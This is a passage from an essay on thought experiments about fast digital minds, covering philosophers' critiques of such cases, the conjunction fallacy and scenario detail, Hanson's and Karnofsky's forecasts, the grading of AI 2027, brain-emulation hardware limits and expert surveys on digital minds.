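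Dennett gives his rule in reply to an imaginary philosopher who wants to suspend the laws of physics and points out that Galileo ignored friction. But anyone could test Galileo's simplification by polishing a slope a little more, rolling a ball down it and seeing which way the results were going. Writers can at least imitate this by raising the speed-up factor in stages, from 1.1 to 2 to 10 to 1,000. If a reader's judgement about the toothache flips at some stage, she should look for something other than speed that changed there. The stages test only her consistency, though, since nobody can check her answer at 1.1 against a real mind.

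Dennett also criticised imaginary cases that philosophers present as possible in principle, such as the brain in a vat. A brain that explores the world expects the right signals whichever way it turns, and someone has to supply them. The same problem affects an upload in a virtual reality. It may look behind any door, and if it runs at a thousand times human speed, the virtual reality program has to work out what is there in a thousandth of the time. Simone's copies are easier to provide for because they receive only the signals that the original Simone received, in the same order.

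Parfit was more tolerant. In *A Response* (1987), he granted that it will remain impossible to copy somebody's brain exactly, but he thought this "merely technically impossible". He contrasted it with floating iron, which the philosopher Gillett had discussed and which Parfit called "deeply impossible". We can easily picture a solid iron bar floating on a pond, but it would have to be lighter than water, and then it is hard to see what would make it iron.

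By this standard, an emulation at a thousand times human speed looks like a technical problem. A living brain at a million times human speed looks deeply impossible, like floating iron, because no nerve made of cells and salt water could carry signals at half the speed of light. Parfit's distinction is therefore more useful here than Dennett's rule, because a writer can use it to identify which doubts technical detail can answer. Describing a scanner can show that making a copy requires better equipment but no new physics. It can't help with the dispute over consciousness, because if only living tissue can be conscious, a conscious emulation is deeply impossible whatever the equipment.

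The distinction doesn't make our verdicts any more accurate. A case may be perfectly possible and still be one that people judge badly.

### Machery on unusual cases and narrative detail

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery distrusts judgements about unusual philosophical cases in general. He also objects that such cases mix relevant facts with irrelevant narrative detail.

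A writer can cut back the narrative. The mug, the newspaper and the emails don't affect how long the copy's second lasts, and St. Jules's example of two brains shows that a fast-mind case needs little story. But his case is as unusual as any other, because every case of this kind needs a mind running at an abnormal speed. The part of the objection about unusual cases therefore applies to the whole subject. The sensible response is to hold the verdict with less confidence and avoid resting a large conclusion on it alone.

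Some stories also seem less unusual than they are. Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote Bostrom's suggestion that we have a "good-story bias". Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so a scenario that makes a good story may seem familiar and therefore realistic. Yudkowsky's tale of humans outwitting their alien simulators is a very good story, so readers may mistake their interest in the plot for a reason to believe it. They are unlikely to make that mistake with the plainer example of a toothache at two clock rates.

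Machery objects to narrative detail, and Wilkes objects to missing background. Describing more of the technology fills in the background but adds narrative that could mislead readers, and cutting the story down to a stipulation does the reverse. No length meets both objections, so a writer has to decide about each detail separately.

### Removing one detail at a time

Dennett and Hofstadter proposed the knob test, in which someone alters a detail of a thought experiment to see whether a reader's intuition changes. A writer deciding which details belong in a story should also check whether altering them changes the argument.

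1. Write down the premises and the conclusion without the story.
2. List every detail in the story, including names, numbers and machines.
3. Delete one detail and check each premise. If every premise is as well supported as before, leave the detail out, even if the story now feels weaker.
4. If a premise loses its support, put the detail back, and note whether it keeps two cases alike or shows that something is possible.
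5. When the list is finished, look for what the story still leaves open. Fill each gap in two different ways. If the conclusion changes, specify the answer.

The fifth step is necessary because deleting things from a story can't reveal what was missing from the start. Here is the procedure applied to Simone's story, whose conclusion is that clock time is the wrong measure of a pain.

| Detail | What happens to the argument without it | Decision |
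|---|---|---|
| Probes in her nervous system | Nothing, provided that the researchers get their record somehow | Remove |
| A record from birth to death | It still works for a single toothache | Remove, unless the conclusion is about whole lives |
| A record down to the molecular level | All the runs would leave out the same things, so they would still match one another, but readers might doubt that anyone is conscious in them | Replace with a stipulation that each run is conscious |
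| The same computations in the same order | Nothing makes the experiences alike | Keep |
| One run of decades and one of less than an hour | Any difference in clock time is enough | Replace with a factor of two |
| A change of clock speed | The premise about clock time needs some change of speed, and this one leaves it open whether pauses count | Replace with a change that slows the signals as well |

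Surprisingly, the runs would be alike even with a poor molecular record, because they all use the same one. The detail is there mainly to persuade us that the copies are conscious, but Mogensen already assumes for the sake of argument that the right kind of simulation would be.

Without the extra technical detail, the thought experiment takes three sentences. A computer simulates a conscious person with a toothache, then runs the same simulation again. The second time, every signal travels at half the speed and every pause lasts twice as long. Are the two toothaches equally bad?

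This is nearly St. Jules's case, with a computer in place of the brains. The second toothache takes twice as much clock time as the first but the same processing time, so the two measures give different results. A reader who was sure about Simone but hesitates here was relying on something in the longer story that the argument doesn't use.

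## Measuring what added detail does to belief

Every detail in a story is one more thing that could be false. This matters when a writer predicts that fast minds are coming, because adding an event to a prediction can never make it more probable. It hardly matters to an argument that needs only a possible case, such as the three-sentence toothache.

Suppose one person predicts that technicians will scan a human brain, and another predicts that they will scan one and run the copy a thousand times faster than the original. Every future that proves the second person right also proves the first one right, but in some futures the technicians get no further than the scan. For any two events A and B,

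P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A if B is certain to happen whenever A does, so a writer can add that the copy's computer will use electricity without making the scenario less probable.

The rule covers events in a prediction, not evidence for it. News that a laboratory has completed one of the steps can raise the probability of the whole scenario, but a fictional account of a laboratory completing that step can't, however well written.

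### Five premises at 80%

Someone who forecasts that a conscious emulation will run at a thousand times human speed this century needs at least five premises:

1. Technicians learn to scan a brain in enough detail.
2. Neuroscientists learn to turn the scan into a working model.
3. Computers become fast and cheap enough.
4. The running model is conscious.
5. Somebody pays to run it at that speed.

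If a forecast requires five independent premises to be true, and each has a probability of 0.8, the forecast has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A reader who finds every premise probable should then think the forecast about twice as likely to fail as to come true. With ten such premises, the probability is 0.11.

Real premises are rarely independent. The general formula multiplies the probability of each premise given that all the earlier ones hold:

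P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁ to Aₙ₋₁)

A society that can model a whole brain has probably invested heavily in computers, so the third premise might have a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true. In the table's third column, the first premise has a probability of 0.8, and each later one has 0.95 given those before it.

| Number of premises | All independent | Each makes the next likely | All true or all false together |
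|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A critic can make almost any forecast look hopeless by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities as if the steps were independent. Scanning a brain, for example, involves preserving it, slicing it, photographing the slices and matching up the photographs. If the scan as a whole started at 0.8, assigning 0.8 to each step and multiplying lowers it to 0.41, although the task is no harder. A team that had managed the first three steps would very probably manage the fourth.

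An outcome also becomes more probable if there are several ways to reach it. Engineers might get a fast digital mind by copying a brain, by designing a mind from scratch, or by letting one evolve in a simulation. If these routes are independent and each has a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ = 0.70

However, the routes may share a premise. If all three need computers to be capable of consciousness, and that has a probability of 0.8, adding routes cannot raise the total above 0.8. If each route also has four independent premises of its own, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability that at least one route holds is about 0.64. Therefore, a writer who wants to show that fast minds are likely does better to sketch three routes than to describe one at length.

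### An earthquake, an invasion and a rise in oil prices

People often judge a prediction more probable when it includes an added detail. This is called the conjunction fallacy when they directly compare the versions with and without the detail. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, students read about Linda, a 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% of the 142 students chose the second.

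Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the extra detail improves the match. When the researchers described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

A detail that suggests a plausible cause can have the same effect as one that is a good match. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of 115 students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, the error rate fell to 29%. Being over 55 was no more probable in the first version, but there it seemed to explain the heart attack.

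The studies most similar to stories about the future used predictions about 1983. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate how likely the predicted events were. Each person saw only one version of each prediction. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few large guesses.

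| Who judged | The outcome alone | Average | The outcome with a cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
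| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

One group of forecasters judged how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and diplomatic relations would be suspended. Their estimate was more than three times as high as their colleagues' estimate of a suspension for any reason. Many of the forecasters had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that it is easier to ask how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded Poland, and that the high answer raises the estimate of both events happening together.

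Some people explain the Linda result by saying that readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters can't have made the equivalent mistake, because those who judged the suspension alone never saw the version that mentioned the invasion.

The separate groups' averages conflict, but they don't show which one was wrong. Perhaps the students who read about the flood alone forgot about earthquakes and guessed too low. In that case, the longer version gave its readers useful information, and their mistake would have been not raising their estimate for floods in general as well. A technical description can help in the same way. If it reveals a route to fast minds that a reader had overlooked, she should raise her estimate that fast minds will arrive by some route, and keep her estimate for that route below it.

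### How robust the fallacy is

Expertise did little to prevent the error in the 1983 studies. Doctors ranking a patient's likely symptoms broke the conjunction rule in 91% of direct comparisons. Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got a version of the Linda problem wrong. Offering students a choice of bets on Linda cut the error rate only to 56%.

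The wording of the question makes a larger difference. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors can disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves noticed that people do much better when they count cases, and thought this was because counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. Other psychologists blame the word "probability", which in ordinary English can mean something like "plausibility". If they are right, people who call Linda a feminist bank teller may be answering a question about plausibility, which is sensible but not what the researchers meant to ask.

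Someone judging a scenario can imagine 1,000 possible futures and write down how many contain a scanned brain, how many of those contain a working copy, and how many of those contain a copy running at a thousand times human speed. Each number can't be higher than the one before it. This doesn't tell her what the first number should be, but it stops a well-told last step from raising that number.

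### Believing what we suppose

Readers of a thought experiment suppose that something is true, and supposing it can make them more confident that it is. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more inclined to expect one. Derek Koehler concluded in a 1991 review of such studies that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true, such as explaining how something could happen, is enough to make them more confident of it.

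In a 1989 study by Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus, mock jurors found a witness more persuasive when she recalled Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi than when she recalled "a few store items", although the purchases had no bearing on who committed the crime. The jurors apparently took the detail as a sign of a good memory. That is a reasonable inference about a witness, who was there, but specifying the brand of an imaginary scanner shows only that the writer can invent details.

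Absorption in a story may also affect belief. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs more consistent with it, and it made little difference whether the researchers had labelled it fact or fiction. Much of this evidence is correlational, so people who already held those beliefs may have become absorbed more easily.

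All these experiments used familiar things, such as elections, shops and floods. Linda's description works because readers have a stereotype of feminists, but they have no experience of emulations. Details that clash can protect people from the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman found that people correctly thought it improbable that a man was bored by music and also played jazz for a hobby. A strange detail about fast minds might therefore make readers more sceptical, while one that matches what they expect of the future might persuade them.

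People's expectations of the future come largely from fiction, which can lead to what Bostrom calls "good-story bias". In a 2002 essay on threats to human survival, he asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without a successor. Such a film would be dull, and the bias makes dull futures seem less probable than they are and exciting ones more probable.

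Emulations might end up doing payroll at one and a half times human speed because running them faster costs too much. That future is too dull to inspire a thought experiment, but it may be more probable than the one in which the fast prisoner plots an escape. A reader can correct for the bias toward vivid scenarios by asking whether she would have considered the fast prisoner at all if his story had been boring.

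### Hanson's society of fast minds

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed account of a society of fast minds. Hanson assumes that brain emulations, which he calls "ems", will arrive in about a century, before other human-level AI, and uses standard findings from economics, engineering and psychology to work out what would follow.

Employers can copy their best worker as often as they like, so wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware that runs an em. Most ems are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. They run at many different speeds and live mainly in virtual worlds. The economy might double every year, month, week or even day. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience as a couple of thousand years.

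Hanson extrapolates many of his details from measurements of people today. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so roughly a tenth of the working day should be breaks. He expects breaks every hour or two, and infers that many ems will do tasks designed to last about an hour. This inference depends on the fatigue figures holding for unmodified copies of human brains, and on employers scheduling work around those figures.

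Hanson gives a psychological reason for such detail, that we tend "to construe the future too abstractly". He hoped to produce something more like a history textbook or a business casebook than a science fiction film. His view is nearly the opposite of the worry about conjunctions. He thinks detail guards against vagueness, because the writer has to specify such things as how long an em works before resting.

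He is modest about the result. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions are right, and for "at least 10%" unconditionally. The second figure would follow from the first if he gave his assumptions about a one-in-three chance of being right and expected the book to be useless otherwise.

### Working out the slowest useful speed

Hanson asked how slowly it would be worth running an em. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains his reasoning. Running an em takes computing power and memory. Halving its speed roughly halves the cost of computing, but the em still needs the same memory, so slowing it down saves money only until memory becomes the main expense.

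If C is the yearly cost of computing at human speed, M the yearly cost of memory and s the speed-up factor, the total cost is

sC + M

The two costs are equal when s = M/C, and Hanson expects the slowest ems to run at about that speed. The next table uses invented values of $1,000 for C and $1 for M.

| Speed compared with a human | Computing | Memory | Total | Saved by halving the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
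| 1 | $1,000 | $1 | $1,001 | 50% |
| 1/10 | $100 | $1 | $101 | 49.5% |
| 1/1,000 | $1 | $1 | $2 | 25% |
| 1/100,000 | $0.01 | $1 | $1.01 | 0.5% |

Hanson calculated the real ratio from estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity and from current hardware prices. He assumed that the ratio of computing prices to memory prices would stay about the same for decades, because both have fallen at similar rates. His answer ranged from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

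| Slowest speed | Processing time in 1,000 years | Processing time since the universe began |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth (highest estimate) | 8 h 46 min | 13,800 years |
| A ten-billionth (middle estimate) | 3.2 seconds | 1.4 years |
| A hundred-trillionth (lowest estimate) | 0.0003 seconds | 1 h 13 min |

(Grace gives a thousand years for the longest of these times, but a millionth of 13.8 billion years is nearly fourteen thousand.)

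At the middle speed, an em that retired to wait for better times would experience a thousand years as about three seconds. Grace comments that "immortality looks a lot like dying".

The claim that slowing down eventually stops saving money deserves much more trust than the number, because it depends only on the premise that memory costs something however slowly an em runs. The number depends on a forecast of prices and on estimates of the brain's capacity, the highest of which is a hundred million times the lowest. It also assumes that a slow em keeps using ordinary memory. An em that took centuries over one thought could presumably be kept in cheap archive storage between steps, which would lower M and make even slower speeds worthwhile.

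### Objections to the method and to the first premise

Scott Alexander reviewed the book with great enthusiasm on his blog Slate Star Codex, but thought Hanson overstated how well people can predict the distant future. Hanson had cited a 1900 article in which John Watkins described life a century later. Watkins expected, for example, that strawberries would be as large as apples and that the language would lose the letters C, X and Q. Alexander counted 28 predictions in the article and found only eight even somewhat correct.

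The missing letters illustrate a problem with Hanson's method. Watkins assumed that people would get rid of anything inefficient, and Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards the best possible institutions. Alexander also found it strange to read two pages on what swear words the far future might use. The detail made him, at least, more aware of how much could go wrong, which supports the suspicion that odd details persuade less than familiar ones.

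Alexander's more serious objection is to the premise that emulation comes before other human-level AI. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had progressed towards human ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. He inferred that AI would take at least 400 years, though the 10% figure implies 200. AI researchers in surveys generally estimated less than 50 years. Alexander complained that Hanson dismissed these surveys but asked no neuroscientists when emulation would be ready. He also argued that inventors seldom copy biology, citing cars, which don't have muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which didn't flap its wings.

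Hanson's premises also make each other less likely. Emulation needs much better computers and a much better understanding of the brain, and both would probably help people trying to build AI by other means. If emulation arrives, we should therefore be less confident that AI is still centuries away. If so, multiplying the separate probabilities of the two premises would overstate the chance that both are true.

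The pages on wages and work breaks can't make up for a weak first premise. But readers who reject that premise can still learn from the argument about memory, which would apply to any digital mind that someone can slow down.

### Karnofsky's shorter description

Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, drew much of his inspiration from Hanson's book but found it "overly specific" in many places and doubted that a real world of digital people would have much in common with it. His own scenario is less detailed, and its digital people are like us except that they can be copied easily, run at different speeds and placed in virtual environments. He also assumes that they are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans can.

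He argues that five kinds of change could follow from this. Digital people could raise productivity enormously. They could test life choices on copies of themselves, which would transform social science. Whoever controlled their surroundings could control their experiences, for better or worse. They could live anywhere computers can run, so they could settle space more easily than we can. And a community that never aged could keep its rulers or its laws for a very long time.

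In his example about social science, a woman wondering whether to take up meditation makes a copy of herself, which meditates for several years at high speed. If the copy likes the results, she takes up meditation too. The example works without details about break schedules, wages or the scanning process, but the copy must stay similar enough to her for its experience to be a guide to hers.

Karnofsky also thinks that any technology that could duplicate human minds and give extreme control over their experiences would have similar consequences, and that digital people are the easiest example to picture. Several different technologies could therefore make his conclusion true, while a claim about how Hanson's ems divide up their working day requires ems specifically.

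This makes his essay less precise. Nobody could use it to choose between two estimates of how fast an emulation would run, and its prediction that the future will be much stranger than films suggest is hard to prove wrong. He relies on fewer premises, but they are still large, since his claims about consciousness, human rights and the ability to do most human jobs each need their own defence.

### What AI 2027 gained by giving dates and numbers

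In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI progress from 2025 to 2027 in stages, with figures for revenue, computing power and test scores, because they thought claims about the future were often "frustratingly vague". They acknowledge that this means describing one of many possible futures. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely.

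Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats his earlier view that events are very unlikely to go exactly as the scenario describes. He is right, but this is true of any scenario with that many claims. If a forecaster makes 15 independent predictions, each with a probability of 0.8, there is only a 3.5% chance that all of them come true, but on average 12 will. She has done well if she gets 12 right, even though her scenario as a whole is false.

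This makes it possible to score a detailed scenario claim by claim. Kokotajlo had already published one in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some misses. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the scenario predicted, and the expected surge in AI propaganda didn't come. One forecaster's good record is encouraging, but people are more likely to remember a scenario that did well than the many that failed.

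AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a report card by the scenario's own authors.

| Claim about 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When a leading company is valued at $500 billion | June | October |
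| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In February 2026, they estimated that measurable progress overall was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario placed the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At the slower pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

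Their calculations show how much the grade depends on the method. Averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. One forecast, about how long a coding task AI can complete, scores 1.04 times the expected pace when measured against the trajectory their model implied, but 0.66 times when measured against the line they originally published, which contained an error.

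Giving a date also had a drawback, because many readers took it as a firm prediction. The authors say that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Marcus treated Kokotajlo's later dates as a postponement. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) has since moved the dates slightly earlier, and Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a further shift towards shorter timelines.

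Outsiders can also score a scenario's predictions, which is useful because authors may be generous to themselves when they decide whether a sentence such as "AIs function more like employees" has come true. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared *AI 2027*'s forecasts of task length with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He concluded that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than either the scenario or benchmark projections suggest, and that the gap is growing. The authors had scored themselves on benchmark tasks, where success is easy to check, so part of the disagreement is about which tasks should count.

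No one can grade *The Age of Em* this way yet, because most of its claims are about a society that begins only after somebody has emulated a human brain.

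## Checking the technical premises against what has been built

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but researchers have mapped and simulated parts of several brains, so a reader can check how much of a fast-emulation scenario already exists. The scenario depends on five premises.

| Premise | Kind of question | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can record a brain in enough detail | Engineering | Wiring mapped for whole fruit flies, but for no whole mammal brain |
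| Someone knows which details matter | Partly experimental, partly philosophical | Unsettled |
| There is enough hardware | Engineering | The largest machines can hold simplified models of human size |
| The model runs faster than real time | Engineering | Achieved for a small patch of cortex, but not at mouse or human scale |
| The running model is conscious | Philosophical | Disputed |

The second premise is only partly testable, because details can matter for behaviour or for experience. Experimenters can test whether a model fly needs gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) to groom. They can't learn from that test whether a copy needs gap junctions to feel pain, since a copy that felt nothing might groom just as well.

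### Mapped brains

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) wrote the most thorough recent review, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They leave consciousness out of the review.

When researchers map a brain from microscope images of thin slices, software traces most of the neurons and people correct its mistakes.

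| Animal | Largest volume imaged finely enough to see synapses | Progress in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | A whole central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons | Finished |
| Larval zebrafish | A whole brain, about 100,000 neurons | Under way |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 2% of its neurons |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | 104 of about 16,000 cells in the original release |

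Images of a whole human brain at this resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and the world's total digital storage is about 16 zettabytes. Compression can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, so it looks as if enough money could solve the storage problem.

Recording a living brain is harder. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The largest recording in mice covered about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible.

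This would be a problem for any forecast that relied on a lifelong recording like Simone's. The mug story needs only a scan of a dead brain and a way to work out how each neuron behaves from its structure. Nobody can do that reliably yet, but researchers have taken a first step by finding that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. The scan is therefore a better starting point for a forecast.

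### Simulated brains and their speeds

Neuroscientists describe a simulation's speed with the real-time factor, which *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) defines as computing time divided by the brain time simulated. This is the inverse of the speed-up factor, so a model with a real-time factor of 20 runs at a twentieth of the brain's speed.

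| Model | Size | Speed compared with a living brain |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of cortex, used as a standard test | Small | 20 times faster |
| Mouse cortex | Almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | About 32 times slower |
| Whole brain at human scale | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Cerebellum at human scale | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | 578 times slower |

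The patch of cortex ran on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. The mouse model ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The figure for its size comes from UEC (2025), one of the institutions behind the model. The figure for its speed deserves a little less trust because it comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025). The two human-scale results are in the review by Zanichelli and colleagues.

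Several teams have put the fruit fly's wiring on specialised chips. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a simulation on 12 of Intel's brain-inspired chips that ran much faster than conventional simulations, though this doesn't show that it ran faster than a real fly's brain. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes fitting 166,700 neurons on a single FPGA.

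Brain simulations are still getting larger. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, the low end of the usual range for a human brain (100 to 1,000 trillion).

None of the human-scale models copies a particular person. The team that simulated 86 billion neurons used brain scans to estimate how likely one 3-millimetre cube of tissue was to connect to another, but didn't know which individual neurons were connected. Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation. They reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up.

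Speed also depends on how much detail a model includes, so a claimed speed-up factor means little until we know what the model leaves out. The SpiNNaker computer was designed to update its simulated neurons once per millisecond of brain time. When researchers used it to simulate the standard patch of cortex with updates every tenth of a millisecond, it at first had to run 20 times slower than real time.

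The best fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues built from the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons, omits much of the biology. It has one adjustable number for the strength of all the synapses and no gap junctions, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated. Even so, 91% of its 164 experimental predictions were correct. Perhaps an emulation could also omit much of the biology, although those tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which are much simpler than reading a newspaper while a mug falls.

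### From a fast circuit to a fast mind

Critch's figure of ten million compares one transistor with one neuron, but simulating a neuron takes far more than one transistor. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron and its synapses needs between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations for each second of activity. An arithmetic unit that performed two billion operations a second could run one such model between 500 and about 6,700 times faster than real time. A chip has many of these units, but simulating a whole mouse brain would mean dividing them among about 70 million neurons.

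Estimates of the arithmetic needed to simulate a whole human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on which biological details matter. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform about 1.74 × 10¹⁸. That is enough arithmetic to run a brain at 1,740 times human speed if the lowest estimate is right, but if the highest is right, El Capitan would need about 18,000 years to simulate one second of thought.

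Moving data usually limits these simulations more than arithmetic does. The processor has to fetch the state of each neuron and synapse from memory, and when a neuron fires, its signal may have to reach neurons on other chips. Processing power has improved about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has improved only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips only 1.4-fold.

The 86-billion-neuron model is a good place to work an example, because its speed is measured. At best it ran 65 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. To reach a thousand times human speed, it would have to run 65,000 times faster. If adding processors always helped in proportion, that would take

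65,000 × 14,012 ≈ 911 million processors

If each one cost $10,000 and drew 500 watts (both invented figures), together they would cost about $9 trillion and draw 455 gigawatts, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States.

Adding processors wouldn't help in proportion, though, because they have to wait for one another. In a typical simulation, each group of chips can work alone only for as long as the shortest delay between two connected neurons. Then they must exchange signals, or a spike could arrive too late. Suppose the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and each exchange takes one microsecond. The highest possible speed-up factor is then

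0.1 milliseconds / 1 microsecond = 100

and no amount of extra arithmetic will raise it.

The wait for fast enough hardware is equally uncertain. At the rates above, a 65,000-fold improvement would take about 20 years if arithmetic is the only limit and about 66 years if the links between chips are. Better methods could shorten the wait. For example, an event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which can cut the arithmetic a hundredfold or more, though the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

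More realistic models would lengthen the wait. Zanichelli and colleagues base their hardware estimates on two designs, and even the more complex one omits the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. Without those changes, Roache's uploaded prisoner could serve a thousand years and remember none of it.

So comparing neurons with circuits gives a rough upper estimate of how fast a digital mind could run. It shows that electronics don't rule out a very fast mind, but we can't use it to predict how fast the first emulation will run or whether anyone could afford it.

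### Words per minute

Language models already produce text faster than people do. English speakers talk at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at roughly 240. At an illustrative 75 words a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, about 30 times as fast as people talk and 19 times as fast as they read.

Output speed is a poor measure of thought, even in humans. Someone who dictates at 150 words a minute and types at 40 doesn't think almost four times more slowly at the keyboard, and someone who sits in silence for an hour still has an hour of experience. So the model's output speed doesn't establish that it thinks 30 times faster than we do or, if it is conscious, that it lives through half an hour in each minute.

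A language model also has no single speed. It can process the words of a question in parallel but writes its answer one piece at a time, so it takes in text much faster than it produces it. Some models write long passages of hidden reasoning before the user sees a word. Engineers can speed up the output by having a small model draft several words for the large one to check at once. If the model had experiences, nobody could say which of these rates was the rate of its experience.

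Unlike an emulation, a language model also has no original brain to compare its speed with, so 75 words can't be converted into seconds of human experience.

### The forecasts of 67 experts

Engineering can't settle whether a running model would be conscious, but there is survey evidence of what people who have thought about the question expect. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 specialists in AI research and policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 academics, including philosophers and cognitive scientists; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

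In the survey, "digital mind" meant any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one at some point. Only 12% of participants put the chance of someone creating one below 50%.

| Created by | Median probability |
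|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants also expected rapid growth, with median estimates that digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. But Caviola and Saad had told them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Someone who thinks that assumption is 40% likely can't consistently give more than a 40% chance to such a system being created by then and growth following at that rate.

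These forecasts offer little support for scenarios about fast minds in particular. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first. A billion humans' worth of welfare could come from a billion minds running at ordinary speed. Shulman and Bostrom's argument from speed is about individual minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, and most participants doubted that such minds would contribute much to the total within ten years.

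Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. In a larger survey they cite, AI researchers and members of the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. That matches their own result, so the bias may not have moved the dates much. But the agreement isn't evidence that the shared assumption about consciousness is true, and no one has a track record of predicting conscious machines.

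### The argument that consciousness is analog

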